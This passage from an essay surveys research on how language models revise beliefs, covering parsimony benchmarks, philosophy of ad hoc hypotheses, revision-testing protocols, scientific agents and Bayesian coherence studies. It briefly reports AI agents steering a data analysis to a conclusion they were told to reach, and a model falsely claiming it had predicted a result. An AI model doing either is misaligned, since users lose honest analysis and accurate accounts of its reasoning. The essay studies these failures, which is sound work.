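The models tested were GPT-5.4, o3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama3-70B, Gemma3-27B and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. All seven scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy with one hidden fact and the smallest trees. Their scores generally fell as the trees grew taller.

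An earlier version of the paper, without GPT-5.4 and o3, gives more detail about items with several hidden facts. Going from one level of the tree to two raised the average number of stated facts from 9 to 14 and of hidden facts from 3.0 to 3.5. This brought accuracy down from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o. With four levels, items averaged about 47 stated facts and 6.6 hidden ones. Every model still explained all the observations in at least 20% of these items, but quality and strong accuracy were extremely low.

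A low average quality doesn't necessarily mean that a model prefers complicated explanations, because failing to explain the observations also scores 0. The types of error are more informative. Sun and Saparov used GPT-4o to classify the mistakes and found that unnecessary hypotheses were the most common type at every tree height. In the sorple item, for example, a model answered that every gomper is rainy and that every dropant is rainy, although the second statement follows from the first.

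Worked examples and further training helped only moderately. Eight worked examples from trees of the same height improved quality and strong accuracy on the taller trees, but examples from the simplest trees did not help significantly. Further training produced gains of 1.5% to 11.0%.

### Simplifying an earlier answer

In Sun and Saparov's test, the model sees all the observations at once and answers once, so the results can't show whether a model simplifies when it revises an earlier answer. Their example suggests how to find out. Suppose the model first sees only the observations about rats and concludes that all rats are mammals. When it then sees one about a squirrel, the smallest change is to add that all squirrels are mammals, which leads to part of the 0.67 answer. A parsimonious reviser would replace both statements with one about rodents. A researcher could present the observations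 all at once in one group of conversations and one at a time in another. If the second group's final answers were more complicated, the cause would be how the model revises, since the evidence would be the same.

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment, which starts with a short definition of a word such as "friend" or "game". One model finds a counterexample, another repairs the definition, and the process repeats. The longest runs lasted 50 rounds for each of 20 concepts and used a random choice among Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at each step. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the results from 1 to 5.

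The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, and their conciseness rating fell from 4.9 to 1.7. Accuracy improved slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped improving. The prompt included an instruction not to merely list exceptions, but the later definitions increasingly read like lists of special cases. Showing the models all the previous rounds made little difference.

This looks very much like the growing list of impure samples, but many of the repairs were responses to invalid counterexamples. Opus judged only 48% of the counterexamples valid in the first round and 9% in the last. Even that was probably too lenient, since Opus accepted 60% of a separate set of 60 counterexamples, while five human raters accepted 32% on average. A model that had rejected the bad counterexamples would have had much less to repair. Some concepts may also have no short and accurate definition,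 so a longer definition is not always a failure to simplify.

### Objections to parsimony

A simple explanation can be less probable than a complicated one. "All rodents are mammals" implies that all rats and all squirrels are mammals, so it can't be more probable than those two statements together. It can be less probable, because it also covers other rodents, such as beavers. Sun and Saparov view the simplest hypotheses as more probable, which can't be right when the simple hypothesis implies its rival. The Bayesian argument avoids this problem by comparing hypotheses that exclude each other, such as "all rodents are mammals" and "rats and squirrels are mammals, but some other rodents are not".

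The length of an explanation also depends on the language it is written in. If a laboratory had a one-digit code for "the thermometer reads six degrees low", blaming the thermometer would be the shortest explanation from the first reading. A mathematical theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever is being described, because one can always add a program that translates between the languages. But this amount can easily be thousands of digits, and blaming the thermometer was shorter by only one digit at the third reading, so the theorem doesn't help in a short conversation. The lengths in that example came from probabilities, so anyone who objects to the code is objecting to the priors.

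The world also need not be simple. Elliott Sober has argued that parsimony is a guide to truth only where background knowledge about the subject supports it. Suppose the three samples with low readings come from a badly run storeroom where half of the jars are contaminated. Impure samples are then much less surprising, so the same three readings favour three separate impurities over a faulty thermometer by 100 to 1. The two explanations are equally likely at the fifth low reading, and a faulty thermometer becomes more likely only at the sixth. A test that marks the single cause as the right answer should therefore give the model information about how common each fault is.

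## How to tell an ad hoc rescue from a principled revision

"Something interfered" is a poor reply to the 74 °C reading, even though it is parsimonious. Philosophers of science have tried to explain exactly why since the 1930s. Their accounts were about scientists who defend a theory against an awkward result, but they apply just as well to a language model that defends an earlier statement.

### Whether anyone can test it

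Karl Popper called a conjecture ad hoc if someone introduces it to explain a particular difficulty and nobody can test it independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he objected to such conjectures partly because he thought science should aim for theories that rule out more and more possible observations. An addition such as "something interfered" explains one awkward result but rules out no further observations.

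Popper's criterion works less well for a famous ad hoc hypothesis in physics. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether. If so, the Earth's motion through the aether should make the measured speed of light depend slightly on its direction. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no such difference. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald each suggested that objects moving through the aether shrink in their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect.

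Einstein called the contraction hypothesis ad hoc and "highly unsatisfactory", and Popper cited it as an example of a hypothesis that nobody could test independently. But Schindler (2018), in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, recounts how the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum corrected Popper in 1959. The hypothesis implied that the apparatus should give a positive result if its speed changed, and the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment looked for this effect but did not find it. Popper accepted the correction but still thought the hypothesis was less testable than special relativity.

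Schindler also doubts that ad hoc changes always make a theory less testable. Suppose people discover that bread from one region of France is harmful and amend "bread nourishes" to "all bread nourishes except that grown in this region". The amended claim looks ad hoc, but a harmful loaf from anywhere else would refute it. If the exception means that bread from that region never nourishes, a nourishing loaf from there would refute it too.

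### Whether it predicts anything new

Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's approach, divided a research programme into a "hard core" of claims that scientists keep and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust. In his view, a programme progresses if each adjustment predicts some new and unexpected fact and some of these predictions come true over time. The proposal that Neptune existed met both conditions, but the proposal of Vulcan met only the first, because astronomers never found the planet. Lakatos can therefore explain why it was reasonable to propose Vulcan and why astronomers were right to give it up.

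On this account, nobody can tell for certain whether a model's reply is an ad hoc rescue or a principled revision when it first appears. For example, the reply "The sample is impure" implies that purifying the sample will raise its melting point, but this prediction doesn't support the reply until someone tests it.

Schindler objects that confirmation doesn't separate ad hoc rescues from principled revisions. He finds no evidence that astronomers regarded the Neptune hypothesis as ad hoc before they saw the planet. The Higgs mechanism explains how particles get their masses, but physicists had called it ad hoc, partly because the theory doesn't determine those masses and they have to insert measured values. Simon Friederich and colleagues argued that the mechanism stopped being ad hoc when the Higgs boson was discovered. Schindler replies that the discovery answered none of the original complaints.

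His other counterexample is weaker. Some creationists might say that God put fossils in the rocks. Every fossil found later fits this hypothesis and so seems to support it independently, but the hypothesis remains ad hoc. Later fossils are hardly independent evidence, though, because they are more of what the hypothesis was meant to explain. Schindler sympathises with this objection.

### Whether the evidence went into making it

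Popper and Lakatos counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. Mercury's orbit was already an old problem when Einstein published general relativity, so by this rule it could not have supported the theory. Elie Zahar suggested asking instead whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory. Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit that way, so it could count fully in the theory's favour.

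John Worrall refined this idea by separating the core of a theory from the quantities it leaves open. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the pattern of light and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. That pattern supports the calculated wavelength only if there is already some reason to believe light is a wave. If the same wavelength then correctly predicts the result of another experiment, such as one with a single slit, that result supports both the wavelength and the wave theory.

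The same applies to "the thermometer reads six degrees low". The model took the six from the 74 °C reading, so that reading supports the figure only if there is other reason to think the thermometer is at fault. If the model then predicts that acetanilide, which should melt at 114 °C, will appear to melt at 108 °C, and it does, the result supports both the claim that the thermometer is at fault and the six-degree figure.

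Some philosophers claim that evidence never supports a theory built to fit it. Deborah Mayo has a simple counterexample. A teacher adds up her students' test scores, divides by the number of students and concludes that the result is the class average. She built this hypothesis entirely from the scores, yet they could hardly support it better. Mayo's criterion is whether a hypothesis has passed a severe test, which is one it would probably have failed if it were false.

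Mayo also discusses a rescue much like blaming the thermometer. In 1919, astronomers photographed a solar eclipse to test whether the Sun bends starlight as much as general relativity predicts. Two sets of results agreed with the theory and a third did not. The astronomers discarded the third set because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo considers this legitimate because the evidence pointed to the damage. Hudson has argued that there were legitimate reasons to question whether the third set was unreliable.

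Jarrett Leplin objects to the whole approach because a theorist's hopes and intentions shouldn't affect how well the evidence supports her theory. The problem would be especially serious for a language model, since nobody can establish which facts it used to produce a sentence. Worrall avoids the problem by asking whether anyone would *need* a given fact to construct the theory, which a researcher can work out from the theory alone.

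### Whether anything else supports it

Schindler considers an assumption added to save a theory ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. Zahar's earlier list of three kinds of ad hocness includes something similar, along with making no new predictions and having none confirmed.

Schindler's best example comes from astronomy. Mercury never appears more than 28° from the Sun, and Venus never more than 47°. In Ptolemy's system, each planet moves on a small circle whose centre goes around the Earth. To explain why Mercury and Venus stay near the Sun, his followers had to stipulate that the centres of their small circles always stay in line with the Sun. Nothing else in their system or physics gave them a reason to think so. Copernicus placed both planets' orbits inside the Earth's, so they could not appear far from the Sun.

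By this standard, "the sample is impure" is not ad hoc, because chemists already know that impurities usually lower a melting point, whereas no such knowledge supports "something interfered." *The magic of ad hoc solutions* proposes a related standard, under which a solution is ad hoc if no explanation backs it or if it does not diagnose the problem.

It isn't always obvious what counts as a good reason. Schindler says Newton's theory gave astronomers good reason to believe in another planet, given the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. But one could equally say that the aether theory gave physicists good reason to believe in the contraction, given Michelson and Morley's result. The difference seems to be background knowledge. Astronomers knew of several planets and had discovered one quite recently, whereas nobody knew of anything that shrank because it was moving.

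People can also come up with reasons for a revision after making it. Lorentz proposed that objects contract as they move through the aether. He argued that the forces between molecules might pass through the aether, as electric forces do, so motion could affect the shape of solid objects. In 1915 he told Einstein that the contraction would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed this argument more, but admitted that he had thought of it only after proposing the contraction. Schindler finds the argument too weak, partly because it requires a highly implausible balance of forces. A language model can write a supporting explanation for almost anything, so researchers have to check whether there is independent evidence for the explanation.

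An ad hoc assumption can also be true. If the Earth goes around the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody in Copernicus's time could see this. Copernicus explained this by saying the stars were much further away than people thought. He was right, but Schindler classifies his assumption as ad hoc because it conflicted with accepted views. Schindler accepts such cases and says an ad hoc hypothesis is permissible when there is nothing better. A grader using Schindler's criterion would mark a model down for a correct idea that conflicted with accepted opinion.

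### The four replies compared

A chemist can test for impurities by recrystallising the sample, which means dissolving it in a hot solvent and letting it form crystals again as it cools. Most impurities stay in the liquid. She can test the thermometer in a mixture of ice and water, which should be at 0 °C. The table applies the accounts to each reply:

| Reply | A new test, and the result it predicts | What the 74 °C reading was needed for | Background support |
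|---|---|---|---|
| Pure naphthalene melts at about 74 °C | Another pure sample melts at 74 °C on a different thermometer | The new melting point | None, and many measurements contradict it |
| The sample is not pure | After recrystallisation, it melts closer to 80 °C | The amount of impurity | Impurities usually lower a melting point |
| The thermometer reads too low | It reads below 0 °C in ice water | The size of the error | Some thermometers are inaccurate, but this one needs evidence against it |
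| Something interfered | None | The whole explanation | None |

The claim that naphthalene melts at 74 °C is easy to test, so it meets Popper's criterion, but its predictions have already failed many times. Testability alone is therefore not enough to make a revision principled. The ice-water test isn't conclusive either, because a thermometer can be right at 0 °C and wrong at 80 °C. Boiling water would test the thermometer closer to the temperature in question.

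The reply "Something interfered" counts as ad hoc on every account, but the model may only have been brief. If the user asks what interfered and the model answers that a draught cooled the thermometer, the user can test that by shielding the thermometer and measuring again. A researcher should ask this follow-up question before calling a reply ad hoc.

The philosopher James Hunt concludes from disagreements between scientists that ad hocness is largely "in the eye of the beholder". The accounts of ad hocness differ on the contraction hypothesis and the Higgs mechanism, but on all of them "something interfered" is ad hoc. Most chatbot replies are probably closer to this simple case than to the Higgs mechanism.

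### Whether prediction counts for more than accommodation

Suppose a model correctly predicts a reading. Does this support its explanation more than if it had been given the reading first and then explained it? In the 19th century, William Whewell thought a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists Leibniz, Duhem and Popper among those who thought prediction counts for more, and Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who disagreed.

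In an example of Maher's, someone watches 99 coin tosses, reports the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Someone else writes down predictions for all 100 tosses beforehand, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 630 billion billion billion. She must have some reliable method, so we should trust her prediction about the last toss and not that of the person who only watched.

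Marc Lange changes Maher's example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Both people can then see the pattern, and we trust them about equally. Prediction mattered in Maher's version because it was evidence of something we could not see in the sequence itself.

Philosophers have proposed several things that a successful prediction might be evidence of. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue that it can be evidence that a theory isn't overfitted, because a theorist can't fit her theory to the errors in data she hasn't seen or used. Peter Lipton worries about fudging, which happens when a theorist forces a theory to fit the data. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, proposed that it had negative weight. Their colleagues could see that this was a fudge,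 but theorists are poor judges of their own work, and a less obvious fudge might go unnoticed. A successful prediction makes it less likely that the theory was fudged.

White compares the theorist to an archer. Her aim is good if her way of choosing theories tends to lead to the truth. A theory's fit with a result is evidence of good aim only if she didn't design the theory to fit that result.

Keynes thought the special value of prediction was "altogether imaginary". A hypothesis proposed before anyone has seen the data usually has some other support, and in his view that support is what makes it stronger. Worrall also denies that it matters in itself whether the hypothesis or the data came first, and he argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher's view is an imperfect version of his own. White disagrees, arguing that even scientists who know all the evidence can't be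 certain how reliable their methods are, so a successful prediction still gives them some evidence of that reliability.

Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate the explanation from the way someone arrived at it. The logical relation between "the thermometer reads six degrees low" and a reading of 108 °C is the same whichever came first. But the order can tell us whether to trust whoever proposed the explanation. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a model understands the problem, in which case it would predict the next reading correctly 90% of the time. Otherwise, it would be right only 10% of the time. These are the probabilities that it understands the problem after three different successes:

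| What happened | Probability that the model understands the problem |
|---|---|
| It saw the reading and then explained it, as it would have done in either case | 50% |
| It predicted the reading correctly on its only try | 90% |
| It made ten independent predictions, and the user kept one that was right | 61% |

Prediction loses much of its value in the last row because a model with no understanding would still be right at least once 65% of the time. Scientists have the same problem when they compare dozens of childhood experiences with dozens of adult traits, because some strong correlations will appear by chance.

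A good record of predictions also doesn't prove that an assumption is principled. Schindler points out that Ptolemaic astronomers could use an arbitrary rule to correctly predict that Mercury and Venus would stay close to the Sun.

### A protocol for language models

These accounts suggest the following way to examine a model's revisions:

1. Before the model sees the evidence, ask what it would conclude from several possible results, and save its answers.
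2. Give it the result. When it has revised its view, start a new conversation, state only the new assumption and ask what else would follow if it were true.
3. Check some of those implications.
4. Ask a question in which the new assumption has an unwelcome consequence, and see whether the model still applies it.

For the naphthalene, the researcher could ask in advance how the model would explain readings of 74, 80 and 86 °C. Impurities usually lower a melting point, so a model that would blame them for both 74 and 86 °C is using an explanation that fits almost anything. The advance answers may be too vague to be useful, for example if the model says an unexpected reading "could have several causes". Asking in advance may also affect the later answer, because a model that sees its earlier prediction can repeat it. It is better to ask for the predictions and present the evidence in separate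 conversations, and to run several of each, because a model's answers vary between conversations.

Saving the answers matters because a model may later claim that it expected the result. *State of the field* quotes Gardner's opinion that a scientist who lied about having predicted her evidence would be about as dishonest as one who fabricated it. A model might make the same false claim without intending to deceive.

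The new conversation in the next step keeps the model from choosing only implications that fit the evidence it has just seen. But the same model still has the same mistaken beliefs, so its agreement with itself isn't independent confirmation. It may also list implications that are true whether or not the assumption is, such as that the sample will melt if heated enough. Following Mayo's idea of a severe test, the researcher should keep only the implications that would probably turn out false if the assumption were false.

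Checks also depend on auxiliary assumptions, so they can fail too. If the recrystallised sample still melts at 74 °C, the thermometer may be wrong, or the impurity may have survived. When the check is an analysis of existing data, the analyst also has many choices to make. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026), Fa and Culjak told two AI agents to analyse the same American health survey, one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression and the other to find no such association. Both succeeded using defensible methods.

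The two results are less contradictory than they look. The first agent estimated that each extra unit of vitamin D reduced scores on a depression questionnaire by 0.0045 points. The second agent's 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.0050 to an increase of 0.0060, so it included the first agent's estimate. The agents still reached the conclusions they were told to reach. A researcher can prevent this by choosing the method of analysis in advance and using new data. For example, in their study of American voters, Gelman and Shalizi found unexpectedly strong support for John McCain in one income group in New York. They had probably learned all they could from that survey, so they thought the natural next step was to look at others.

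The last step, testing whether the model will stand by an inconvenient assumption, requires an unwelcome consequence that isn't also evidence against the assumption. Suppose the model says that the thermometer reads six degrees low. If the user then measures pure acetanilide and gets the correct 114 °C, a model that withdraws its claim is responding properly to new evidence. The user could instead say that she is about to publish the melting point of a new compound, which she measured as 114 °C with the same thermometer. The model should tell her that the true figure is probably about 120 °C and that she should measure it again. If it congratulates her on the result, it blamed the thermometer only to explain the naphthalene.

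### Predictions recorded before each experiment

Some recent research agents, which are language models that plan and run experiments, have similar requirements built in. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps several rival causal models, each consisting of a diagram of what affects what and a set of equations. The agent chooses an experiment on which the rivals disagree, and it must record what each one predicts before running any experiment. It then describes what each causal model got wrong and edits it, changing numbers and equations before changing the diagram. Finally, it tests the edited version against all earlier results and discards it if it explains the latest result but contradicts an earlier one.

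One test used 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of physics. GPT-5.5's average score for explaining these laws rose from 52% with an ordinary agent to 75% with EvoSCM, and the share of single attempts that succeeded rose from 7% to 56%. In another test, agents had to work out which genes control which others in 45 simulated networks. GPT-5.6-Luna found the complete network 19% of the time with the ordinary agent and 77% of the time with EvoSCM.

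Zhao and colleagues say that recording predictions prevents the agent from rationalising its failures afterwards. To see which parts of the system mattered, they changed one part at a time:

| Version of the agent | Explanation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete EvoSCM | 75.1% | 0.0003 |
| Free rewriting instead of specific edits | 70.7% | 0.0005 |
| One causal model instead of six | 63.3% | 0.0068 |
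| Hypotheses in ordinary text | 48.2% | 0.0782 |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5% | 0.1050 |

None of these versions removed only the recorded predictions, so we can't tell from the results how much the predictions contributed. Explicit causal models and well-chosen experiments clearly helped a lot.

In one simulated world, the agent started with a simple formula for how a force weakened with distance. By round 30 it had added a factor that weakened the force further, because its predictions were too high at intermediate distances. By round 59 it had also changed the formula at short distances, where some errors remained. Both changes were accommodations, and someone who saw only the list of repairs might have called them ad hoc. Zhao and colleagues knew the simulated world's true law, so they could tell that the changes led towards it. They say the next step is real experiments, where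 measurements are noisy and nobody knows the answer in advance.

### Checking an anomaly before changing a principle

An agent that revises its principles after every surprise will sometimes revise them because of a broken instrument. *TRIAGE-PIEVO* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) modifies an agent called PiEvo to prevent this. The modified agent can use a surprising result to choose what to try next, but it needs stronger evidence before it changes a principle.

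Their argument begins with the costs. A false principle distorts every later prediction, whereas waiting only delays a discovery. In theory, the agent should revise only if the probability that the anomaly is real exceeds

cost of a false revision ÷ (cost of a false revision + cost of a missed discovery)

If a false revision is 19 times as costly, for example, the agent should be at least 95% sure. In practice it uses three checks, each of which permits something more:

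| Check | What it permits | Equivalent for the naphthalene |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement in the same way | Using the result to guide the search | Melt the sample again with the same thermometer |
| Measure the same thing in an independent way | Proposing a new principle | Use another thermometer |
| Have an independent evaluator test the principle on new cases | Accepting the principle | Have another laboratory test other samples |

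The last check is close to what Lakatos required, because a principle has to succeed on cases that played no part in its creation. If one of these tests later contradicts an accepted principle, the agent withdraws that principle and any others it derived from it. Testing on new cases suits general principles better than claims about one object. Testing other samples can't show whether this one is impure, so the chemist would have to recrystallise it.

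Li and colleagues deliberately gave the agent corrupted results in some tests. Versions without the checks accepted all of them, while the complete system accepted none and also found every real effect the researchers had planted, though these effects were large. On ordinary tasks, the complete system found 92.4% of real effects and made false revisions at a rate of 4.8%. That rate rose to 34.5% without the tests on new cases, and to 45.8% when a repeat of the same measurement counted as independent evidence. The last result is a good reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself in a new conversation as confirmation.

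The complete system also found better solutions than PiEvo to four design problems, such as identifying superconducting materials. Depending on the language model, it averaged 80% to 83% of a published reference value, while PiEvo averaged 63% to 70%. Part of this improvement came from searching more widely. In a smaller experiment with twelve runs of each version, PiEvo scored 64.8%, PiEvo with only the checks added scored 60.6%, and the complete system scored 66.0%. Checking evidence can therefore make an agent's results slightly worse when little of the evidence is bad.

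Both papers measure whether agents reach good answers, and Li and colleagues also count false revisions. Neither assesses whether the revisions are ad hoc. Counting false revisions doesn't show this, because a false explanation, such as the hypothesized planet Vulcan, need not be ad hoc.

In *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, Votsis proposes a measure of ad hocness that he hopes will help machines take over scientific work. He admits that it is impractical as it stands and tries to derive a more usable version. In a cruder method, people would judge whether a model could name a test of its assumption when asked, whether background knowledge supported the assumption, and whether the model applied it even when doing so was inconvenient. They should report these judgments separately, because an assumption like Lorentz's contraction can do well on one and badly on another.

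## Comparing an update with the model's own probabilities

Judging whether a revision is ad hoc requires some knowledge of the subject, such as how impurities affect a melting point. If a model gives probabilities, a researcher can also use a test that requires much less of this knowledge. The researcher uses some of the model's probabilities to calculate how much the evidence should have changed its belief, then compares this with how much the belief actually changed.

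### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. Bayes' theorem is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

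Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that the naphthalene sample is impure. The user then reports that the sample melted gradually over several degrees. Impure samples tend to do this, and a pure one can appear to if someone heats it too fast. The model says that such a result has a probability of 0.8 if the sample is impure and 0.3 if it is pure. The calculation goes like this:

1. The prior odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.
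2. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.3 = 2.67.
3. The posterior odds are 1.5 × 2.67 = 4.
4. Odds of 4 mean a probability of 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8.

Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. If they had been 0.08 and 0.03, the result would have been much more surprising, but the model should still have moved to 0.8.

### A test without an answer key

A researcher can ask a model for the prior, the two likelihoods and the posterior in separate conversations, then check whether the answers are consistent. In the example, a posterior of 0.8 is consistent with the other answers. If the model gives 0.65, it has underreacted, because it has multiplied its odds by 1.24 when its own likelihoods implied a factor of 2.67. If it gives 0.95, it has overreacted, because it has multiplied its odds by almost 13.

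The researcher doesn't need to know whether the sample is impure, so the test also works for questions that nobody can answer yet. *BASIL* (2025) uses this comparison to study how models give in to their users' opinions.

If the model's probabilities are inconsistent with each other, the test can't show which one is wrong. For example, a posterior of 0.65 would have been correct if the model had given likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.65. This is Duhem's problem again, applied to probabilities instead of statements.

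The conversations are separate because a model that can see its earlier answers could pass just by using Bayes' theorem to calculate the posterior from them. But a model's answers may not be consistent across separate conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checked whether models obey basic rules, such as giving equivalent claims the same probability and making the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 100%. Models often broke these rules across conversations, while the stronger ones mostly obeyed them within a single dialogue.

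This could mean that the stronger models are coherent only when they can see their earlier answers. It could also mean that their answers vary randomly from one conversation to the next, as Smolin and Wilder found. Asking each question many times and averaging the answers reduces this variation. If the averages still don't fit together, random variation is unlikely to explain the incoherence.

### Whether larger models are more coherent

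Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, applied the test to models that had only learned to predict text and had no chat training. In one item, a speaker's favourite author might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The researchers got all their numbers from token probabilities:

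- The prior is the probability of each name after "My favourite author is".
- The likelihood is the probability of the words about social observers when the name comes first.
- The posterior is the probability of each name when the words about social observers come first.

A language model processes text from left to right, so it computes the likelihood and the posterior from different texts, and its design doesn't guarantee that the two are consistent.

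GPT-4o wrote the items, which covered ten categories and produced 6,460 combinations of two options, a piece of evidence and an opening passage. For each combination of options A and B with evidence E, Imran and colleagues calculated two quantities:

expected update = log [P(E | A) ÷ P(E | B)]

observed update = log [P(A | E) ÷ P(B | E)] − log [P(A) ÷ P(B)]

Here P(E | A) means the probability of E given A. Bayes' theorem requires the two updates to be equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between them over all the combinations. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. These are the results for three of the five model families:

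| Model | Weights (billions) | BCC | Gradient of the line | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

The BCC was higher in larger models, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of weights was 0.91. It also rose with scores on all six benchmarks the researchers compared it with, and four of these relations were statistically significant.

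The coefficient can't show whether updates are the right size. A model that always moved a tenth as far as it should (on the logarithmic scale) would have a BCC of 1. The gradient is more informative about size, and it would also be 1 if the updates were coherent. It was below 0.5 for every model in the table, so these models moved much less than their own likelihoods implied.

Scatter explains part of this shortfall. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, its gradient equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the observed updates divided by the spread of the expected ones. For the larger Llama model, dividing the gradient (0.457) by the correlation (0.739) gives 0.62, so its observed updates varied 62% as much as the expected ones. Its updates were therefore too small even apart from the scatter. Imran and colleagues found that the gradient was lower when the evidence was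 less probable text, but they leave the cause to future research.

They also tried averaging the squared difference between the two updates, which would be 0 for a perfect reasoner. But it would also be 0 for a useless model that gave every token the same probability, because both updates would always be 0. They suspect that Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because they used this sort of error measure. Reporting the correlation and the gradient together avoids both problems.

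The largest model Imran and colleagues tested has about 15 billion weights. The trend with size is clear within that range, but we can't infer from it how coherent today's leading models are, because they are much larger and have had extensive further training.

### When more evidence made predictions worse

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used real medical records to run the test on chat models. They randomly divided each patient's measurements, such as age, weight and blood glucose, into two groups. They showed a model the first group and asked whether the patient would count as diabetic, to be answered T or F. In a second turn, they showed it the remaining measurements and asked again. The probabilities of the T and F tokens gave the model's prior in the first turn and its posterior in the second. The researchers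 also obtained likelihoods for the second group of measurements and used them to calculate what the posterior should have been.

The average squared difference between the stated and calculated posteriors was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of about 24 to 50 percentage points. The largest average difference reported in the paper's abstract is 30%. Both figures can be right because squaring gives more weight to larger gaps.

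The records include the actual diagnoses, so Pal and colleagues could also check which probabilities were most accurate. For the six models other than GPT-4o, the stated posterior predicted the diagnosis less accurately than either the calculated posterior or the prior, so seeing the second half of the record made their stated predictions worse.

Pal and colleagues accept that poor ways of extracting confidence may explain some of the inconsistencies. The models had to answer with a single character, so they couldn't reason first, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* also found that models did not update accurately without reasoning. Pal and colleagues had tried asking for probabilities in words, but the models often refused. The likelihoods are another weak point, because it is hard for anyone to say how probable a particular combination of measurements is in a diabetic patient.

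In *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others followed rules of thumb that the models had learned, and these often did better on the task than exact Bayesian updates. They infer that the models' own probabilities describe the world badly, in which case combining them correctly preserves their errors. So when a model's stated posterior differs from the one calculated from its own probabilities, the calculated one isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

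Pal and colleagues also tested whether models act on their probabilities. They asked models for the probability of future events, then offered them bets at the odds from a forecasting website. Each model chose the side favoured by its own probability in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models usually chose the other side. In a test with a fair coin, every model except Gemma consistently picked the right side, so most of them understood the task. However, if a model's probability is close to the one implied by the website's odds, a small change in the model's probability between conversations is enough to reverse the bet.

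The models were more consistent when a user challenged their answers, for example by saying an answer was wrong. A sensible model should keep the answers it is most confident in. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model always kept confident answers more often than doubtful ones, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

### Forecasts compared with a crowd

A researcher who can't get reliable likelihoods from a model can compare its update with someone else's. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Its benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. Each model gave a forecast without the news, then gave another that took the news into account, in a new prompt with a later date. The researchers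 compared the model's change in forecast with the crowd's. They tested six small models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often move in the right direction but not far enough. Their figures only weakly support the claim about direction. A forecast could go up, go down or stay the same, and the models agreed with the crowd on direction in 21% to 35% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing.

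But the models could report their stated forecasts only on a scale from 1 to 10. If the crowd moved from 60% to 62%, a model whose forecasts matched the crowd's exactly would probably repeat its previous score, and the researchers would count this as a failure to move up. When they asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the best model's answer matched the crowd's movement 49% of the time. It seems that these models could judge the direction to some extent but couldn't express it as a difference between two scores.

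The coarse scale also makes it harder to tell whether the updates were too small. The main measure of update size is the average squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, which doesn't show whether the model moved too far or not far enough. The larger reasoning models favoured "still" when asked for a direction, which is better evidence of underreaction.

The crowd is an imperfect standard too. The researchers picked the news by searching for articles similar to a comment on the website, so the crowd may have changed its estimate for some other reason. A model that correctly ignored an irrelevant headline would then have scored lower.

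Giving the models every news item since the first forecast, instead of only the latest, did not help. The best model's agreement on direction fell from 49% to 44%, and the larger models more often predicted a rise when the crowd hadn't moved.

### Sixteen pieces of scientific evidence

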